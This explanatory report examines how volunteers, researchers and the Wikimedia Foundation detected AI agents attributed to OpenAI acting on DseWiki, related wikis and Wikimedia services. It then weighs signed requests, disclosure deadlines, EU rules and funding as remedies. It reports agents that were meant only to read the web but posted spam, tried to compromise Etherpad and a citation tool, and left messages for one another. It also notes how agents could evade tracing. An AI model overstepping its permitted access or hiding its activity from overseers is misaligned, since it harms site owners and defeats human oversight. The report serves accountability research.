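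A shared string links a site to the DseWiki agents, which OpenAI has acknowledged. Where the resemblance is looser, the operator remains unknown. Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The search may also become less reliable over time because the agents' names and phrases are now public and a prankster could copy them. Copying cannot, however, explain posts that a site reliably dated to June.

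Swarmchasers' members search for agents unpaid, which makes them volunteer overseers in the same sense as Wikipedia's patrollers. Von Arx and Yoon work for nonprofits that study AI, so they are better described as independent researchers. Neither group had any responsibility for the affected sites. The owners of several of the sites, including a schoolteacher and two Polish technology workers, did not reply to Reuters, and there is no sign that any of them had recognised the activity as the work of AI agents. Leitner told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners.

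### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

The Wikimedia Foundation started its own investigation after these reports. On 5 October it announced that it had found three kinds of activity by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length.

First, the agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without the approval that bots need. Nearly all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", pages set aside for practice, and none appeared on pages that general readers normally see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation considered these few potentially malicious because they seemed intended to make the tool fetch data from other websites.

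Second, agents tried to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, and to fetch data from other sites through it. Both attempts failed. Other agents used it to take notes about their tasks, but the Foundation found no sign that they coordinated there.

The third kind of activity was heavy traffic. The agents made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service for searching Wikidata. The Foundation said this "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

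Detecting the agents was mainly a job for paid staff. Patrollers have little reason to look at sandboxes, where people are supposed to make strange edits. They also cannot see most of the traffic, since reading a page leaves no entry in its public history. The Foundation's staff can examine server logs, but an overloaded service looks much the same whoever causes the problem. Nearly five months passed between the outage and the public statement. Even with its own logs, the Foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents, and it expressed concern about the "difficulty and effort" of tracing them.

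The known damage to Wikipedia's articles was therefore very small. The Foundation was more worried about what agents could do next, such as making misleading edits in large numbers. Greig reports that the Foundation also said its employees increasingly have to clean up after AI agents.

### Public pages and private logs

Volunteers see what an agent leaves on a public page. That was enough to stop TomWikiAssist, because the harm was in the articles and the account could cause more only by continuing to edit Wikipedia. It was not enough on DseWiki, where each page was only a small part of an activity spread over many sites. The moderator could make little sense of the posts without knowing the agents' task.

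OpenAI could see far more than volunteers could. Bot Mutiny reports that by early October the company was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No group of volunteers could do this, even if OpenAI gave them the files.

Outside reviewers may not see everything a company's agents have done, even when the company invites them in. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, nonprofits that study AI risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI set the terms of their review. It covered roughly the week of the break-in, and the researchers had only a few days at the company's offices. They could not have been expected to find the agents' posts on DseWiki, which had stopped before that week.

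The DseWiki case also allows a more hopeful conclusion. OpenAI had kept quiet, and its reply to Congress did not name the wiki, but four outsiders then reconstructed much of what had happened from public page histories and server logs. Five days later, other people had found more than ten other sites, and within a month the Wikimedia Foundation had checked its own systems. If DseWiki had kept no public history, or if the moderator's deletions had erased every trace, the public might still not know. The European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but it confirmed this only after the story appeared and would not say when the report arrived.

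This is good evidence that open records help people hold a company to account afterwards, but the case that they help people stop agents is much weaker. The posts were public for the whole of the busiest week, and nobody outside OpenAI is known to have understood them at the time. The researchers found them two months after the main activity ended, and only because another incident prompted them to look. Once they published examples, the crowd worked very quickly because anyone could search for the same strings, much as every ad blocker can reuse one filter rule.

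The agents were also unusually easy to trace. They posted messages in public for other agents to read, and many used OpenAI's name. An agent working alone would not need to leave messages. Agents could also communicate through private accounts or word each message differently, which would leave volunteers no shared string to search for. The volunteers on r/changemyview had a complete public record of the Zurich accounts' comments for months, but it didn't help them detect the accounts.

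The table gives the answers for each case. "Delay" starts at the first known activity, except in the last row, where it starts at the May outage.

| Case | Who noticed | Delay | Operator identified? | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/changemyview | Nobody; the researchers told the moderators | About four months | Yes, by its own disclosure | The experiment finished |
| TomWikiAssist | Volunteer patrollers | Days | Yes; he later spoke to the press | Volunteers blocked it |
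| HermeneuticMind | Volunteer editors | Unknown | No | It stopped, and Wikipedia blocked it |
| DseWiki | The moderator saw spam; independent researchers recognised agents | Nine days; about three months | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it | Probably OpenAI |
| Related sites | Independent researchers and volunteers | Up to about four months | Linked to OpenAI in some cases | Unknown |
| Wikimedia's sites | The Foundation's investigation | Nearly five months | The Foundation believes it was OpenAI | Unknown |

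## What would volunteers need from AI companies, platforms and governments?

DseWiki's moderator could delete pages but couldn't find out who ran the agents or have them switched off. Volunteers in that position depend on others to identify the operators and switch off the agents.

### Knowing which agent is which

Browsers and bots normally send websites a short name for themselves, but their operators can choose any name. The Signpost reported in December 2025 that Giuseppe Lavagetto, an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, had found that most of the traffic using the names of well-known AI companies' bots came from unrelated cloud providers. Blocking those names would therefore mostly block traffic that uses them falsely.

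Even an honest company may struggle to say whether a bot is its own. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that large companies don't always know what their own staff are doing, and several teams may collect the same data. Some companies also ignore a site's instructions to bots or get around its limits on traffic.

A signed request is much harder to fake. The company creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software uses the secret key to sign details of each request, such as the site's address and the time, and the site checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the company's name but can't create a valid signature, and a copied signature soon expires.

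The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group to adapt the method for bots and agents. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent the same year, but signing is still voluntary.

Companies would need to add signatures at the point where traffic leaves their network, which agents don't control. The agents on DseWiki were only supposed to read the web but found a way to write on it, so they might also have found a way to leave off a signature. Wiki software would also have to show the verified operator in the page history, where patrollers could see it, and an old hobby wiki may never get that update.

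A signature also identifies only the key holder, who may not be the person who gave the agent its task. The identifiers proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* would provide more of this information, but only for operators who use them. Someone running an agent at home can send unsigned requests, and a site can't reject these without blocking ordinary readers, whose browsers don't sign requests either.

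Declaration makes honest agents easier for volunteers to manage, but it doesn't make dishonest ones much easier to find. Suppose a wiki has 9,000 accounts run by people, all harmless, and 1,000 run by agents, of which 100 are harmful. If 90% of the harmless agents and 10% of the harmful ones declare themselves, volunteers can supervise 820 declared agents. But 90 harmful agents remain among the 9,180 undeclared accounts. That is about 1%, the same as the share of harmful accounts on the whole wiki.

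Volunteer projects also have little say in how agents will work. Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* argues for giving Wikimedia a formal role in the body that maintains shared standards for agents. One of those standards, MCP, gives agents a common way to get information from other services. It is designed to make agents easier to deploy, but that doesn't necessarily make them easier for a website to refuse. The Wikimedia Foundation wants website owners to be able to "easily identify" AI systems "and choose how they interact with our services", Greig reports.

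### Prompt warnings when agents misbehave

A useful warning to a site's owner would list the pages the agents changed, when they changed them, the task they were trying to complete and the name of someone who can stop them. The company may be able to find all this in its own records, while outsiders needed weeks to reconstruct part of it for DseWiki.

OpenAI has warned some of the organisations its agents affected. By early October it had notified Australian authorities about six government websites, according to Bot Mutiny. But Satter and Seetharaman found that Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, had heard nothing from the company by 9 September. The right person may be easier to find at a government department than at a hobby wiki, but OpenAI could have left a message on the wiki.

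On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what people intended. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to report simple cases publicly within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer.

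If this framework had existed when a computer at an OpenAI address first visited DseWiki on 21 June, a six-day deadline would have produced a report by the end of the month, more than two months before the story became public. That would have been too late to prevent most of the edits, but people could have started looking for other affected sites much sooner. However, the case involved third parties, so OpenAI would probably have put it on the slower track. That can be reasonable, because an early report might reveal a weakness that a site hasn't fixed. The company says it may publish an initial notice while it investigates.

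A deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the problem. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face, several weeks afterwards. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the first six reports as covering behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice that incident.

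The company also decides what to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees knew about the wiki for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

California and the European Union already require some reports, but neither requires a company to warn the owner of an affected website.

| Arrangement | What must be reported | Who receives the report | Time limit |
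|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | A state emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, such as major security breaches or serious harm to health | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
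| OpenAI's framework (voluntary) | Misalignment, even if its importance is uncertain | The public | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |

Spam on a little-used wiki doesn't fit the legal categories well. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes this point about the EU code, and adds that reports made under the code don't go to the public. A law could fill the gap by requiring companies to notify a site's owner whenever their agents have written to the site without permission, even if no one can show serious harm.

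US senators from both parties have suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. That would give companies a stronger reason to control their agents, but also a reason to keep quiet about incidents that nobody else could trace. Liability would therefore work better if the law also penalized companies for concealing incidents.

### Open data and protection for researchers

X's open data let outsiders study AI note writers without the company's help. R Street, a think tank, found these accounts by looking for the value "apiEarnedIn" in X's enrolment records. It could then count their notes and compare how people rated them. X didn't identify the accounts' operators or the models they used, so R Street couldn't check whether several accounts belonged to one company. Researchers also need separate access to figures on likes and reposts to study how notes affect a post's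 audience. X publishes its open data by choice and could stop.

AI companies could publish records of what their agents did when they went wrong, such as the addresses they wrote to and the times of their posts. The Wikimedia Foundation published a list of the edits it attributes to OpenAI. If OpenAI released its own list, volunteers could compare the two and look for sites that both had missed. Before publishing, the company would have to remove private information and give site owners time to fix any weaknesses.

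Researchers who investigate a company also risk being sued. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but few volunteers could afford to defend themselves against such a lawsuit. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules, reduces this risk. Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing the companies' models in good faith.

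Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. A volunteer who tests whether agents could write to somebody else's wiki still needs the owner's permission, and a government would have to change the law to protect the volunteer from prosecution. Safe-harbour rules also need to exclude experiments like the one on r/changemyview, where researchers deceived the people the rules should help.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, gives researchers some access to the largest platforms' data. Researchers must belong to a research organisation to get data that isn't public, so an informal group like Swarmchasers would need to work with a university or similar body to get it.

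### Trusted flaggers and labels in the EU

The Digital Services Act also created "trusted flaggers", and platforms must handle their reports of illegal content first. The scheme has applied across the EU since February 2024. National regulators choose the flaggers, which must have relevant expertise, be independent of platforms and publish an annual report on their work.

A fact-checking charity could qualify, but an individual moderator can't because the status is only for organisations. The scheme also covers only illegal content, and a made-up article about a beetle is usually legal, as is most of what the agents wrote on DseWiki. The scheme governs what platforms do about content they host, so it doesn't require an AI company to respond to a wiki that its agents have filled with spam.

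The EU's labelling rules have more to do with volunteers' daily work. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems have had to ensure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Organisations using AI must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

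A reliable watermark in AI-generated text could save Wikipedia's volunteers many arguments over whether a chatbot wrote something. If human text almost never carried the watermark, false accusations would be rare even where few pages were AI-generated. But volunteers would need a free tool to detect it. An unmarked article could also still be AI-generated, because rewriting the text may remove the watermark and people who run models on their own computers can switch it off.

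The EU's rules also don't require most Wikipedia contributors to disclose their use of AI. They exempt personal, non-professional use and text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. A hobbyist who pastes a chatbot's answer into an article breaks Wikipedia's rules but probably not the EU's. Volunteers must therefore rely on marks added by AI companies. Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

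### A shared record of incidents

A moderator who sees strange posts would benefit from a way to check whether other sites have had the same trouble. The best-known public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and is run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article. Submissions wait in a queue until an editor checks them and decides whether each describes a new incident or one already in the database.

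By 2026 the database held more than 1,300 incidents, an average of about five a week since it opened. Editors working at that pace would struggle to keep up if agents began affecting many small sites at once. Greig reports that researchers found OpenAI agents had scraped data from more than 50 organisations' websites in six months. At the average rate, editors would need about ten weeks to make a separate entry for each organisation. They could record the scraping as a single incident, but a site owner might then have trouble finding the relevant details.

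The database also includes only incidents that somebody has written about. It is more likely to include a famous company's mistake than odd edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki, so its totals don't measure how often AI causes harm. Before September 2026, a search for the DseWiki agents would probably have found nothing, because no journalist had reported on them.

Software can sort reports faster. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry's AI-generated explanation is that the event counts as an "incident" because users had already lost files. This saves editors time, but the explanation is based on an article, so it can't correct the journalist's errors or add cases that journalists missed.

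A list of suspicious usernames, addresses and phrases might be more useful for detecting agents than descriptions of past incidents. A moderator could search it for a name like "OpenAIResearcher" and find other sites with the same visitor. Somebody would have to check new entries, since a prankster could add an innocent person's username. They would also have to remove outdated entries, which build up easily in filter lists.

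### Who should pay?

Supporters of outside funding can point to costs that more volunteer effort can't cover. The Wikimedia Foundation's bandwidth use has risen by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Petrillo and Müller report that bots account for only 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Nearby servers can cheaply deliver the popular articles that people often read, but bots also collect obscure pages, which the main data centres have to supply. The DPGA, which supports open digital projects, describes similar costs at projects with far less money (DPGA, 2026).

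Grants could also pay for editors, legal advice and someone to answer urgent reports at night. R Street, a think tank, proposes rewarding the people who rate Community Notes, starting with badges and moving up to better tools and free subscriptions. It warns that the most valuable rewards would also attract the most cheating. Badges might help keep raters, but wiki moderators would still lack access to AI companies' records.

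One objection is that money gives the payer influence. This can happen even when the rules are public, as with Acceptable Ads, under which large advertisers paid the company that let their adverts through. An AI company that funded most of an incident database could threaten to stop paying if editors reported its failures too prominently. Even without a threat, editors might play down those failures because they would know who paid their salaries. Government money carries a similar risk if officials dislike what volunteers publish.

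Another objection is that volunteers already subsidise AI companies. *Mining the commons* argues that companies use volunteers' work to build private products and return nothing of value to the shared project. Contributors can't allow public uses of their work while refusing corporate ones. When the companies' agents damage the same project, volunteers repair it for free. On this view, a small grant could make things worse by letting a company present as charity work that it should pay for.

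These objections call for different remedies. Refusing company money protects a project's independence but leaves the burden on volunteers. Charging companies for what they use comes closer to answering both objections. Wikimedia already does this through Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for large commercial users. The content remains free, and customers pay for a more convenient way to collect it. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* defends the service as a matter of fair conditions. But companies can still collect the content without paying, and a project that came to depend on two or three large customers would again have to worry about upsetting them.

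A compulsory fee, paid into a fund that neither the companies nor a minister could direct, would offer more protection. The fund could spread its grants over several years, so that nobody could punish a project for one unwelcome decision. Applying for grants might still leave small projects with less time for checking.

### How much should governments do?

R Street argues that governments should mostly leave decentralised moderation alone. Its main worry about European-style rules is that officials could use them to press platforms to remove lawful speech. Community Notes avoids this because no official or approved fact-checker chooses the corrections. R Street also wants to keep Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users write. Without it, X might be sued over a mistaken note and decide the programme wasn't worth the risk.

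The think tank also wants Congress to override some state AI laws. It found that the most productive AI note writers up to March 2026 belonged to small operators, often individuals, who would struggle with 50 different sets of rules on audits, disclosure and liability, whereas a large company could hire lawyers. This argument had weakened by June, when the largest operator was X's parent company.

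R Street's evidence supports the claim that Community Notes can work without officials choosing the notes. It doesn't show that European rules would stop Community Notes from working, because the study didn't compare places with different rules, and X runs the programme in the EU too. R Street itself supports transparency requirements that would let researchers see how these systems perform, and public funding for the statistics that note writers cite.

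Much of what volunteers need from AI companies doesn't require the government to judge speech. For example, an official can require OpenAI to tell a wiki's owner about edits made by its agents without deciding whether any sentence is true. R Street's concern about small operators is harder to address. A law could require detailed reports only from the largest companies, as California's does, and ask a person running one agent only for a working contact address.

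Volunteers would also benefit from a right to have complaints answered. The Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to tell people who report illegal content what they decided. An equivalent rule for agents could give an AI company two working days to say whether a reported agent was its own and whether it had stopped the agent. If the company didn't answer, a regulator could use the matching method in *Who Owns This Agent?* to trace the agent through the supplier's logs.

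Companies would also need protection from false complaints, which people could use AI to send in large numbers. One safeguard would be to require each complaint to include the affected page, the time and a copy of what the agent posted. DseWiki's moderator could have supplied all of that on 2 June, two weeks before the busiest week.
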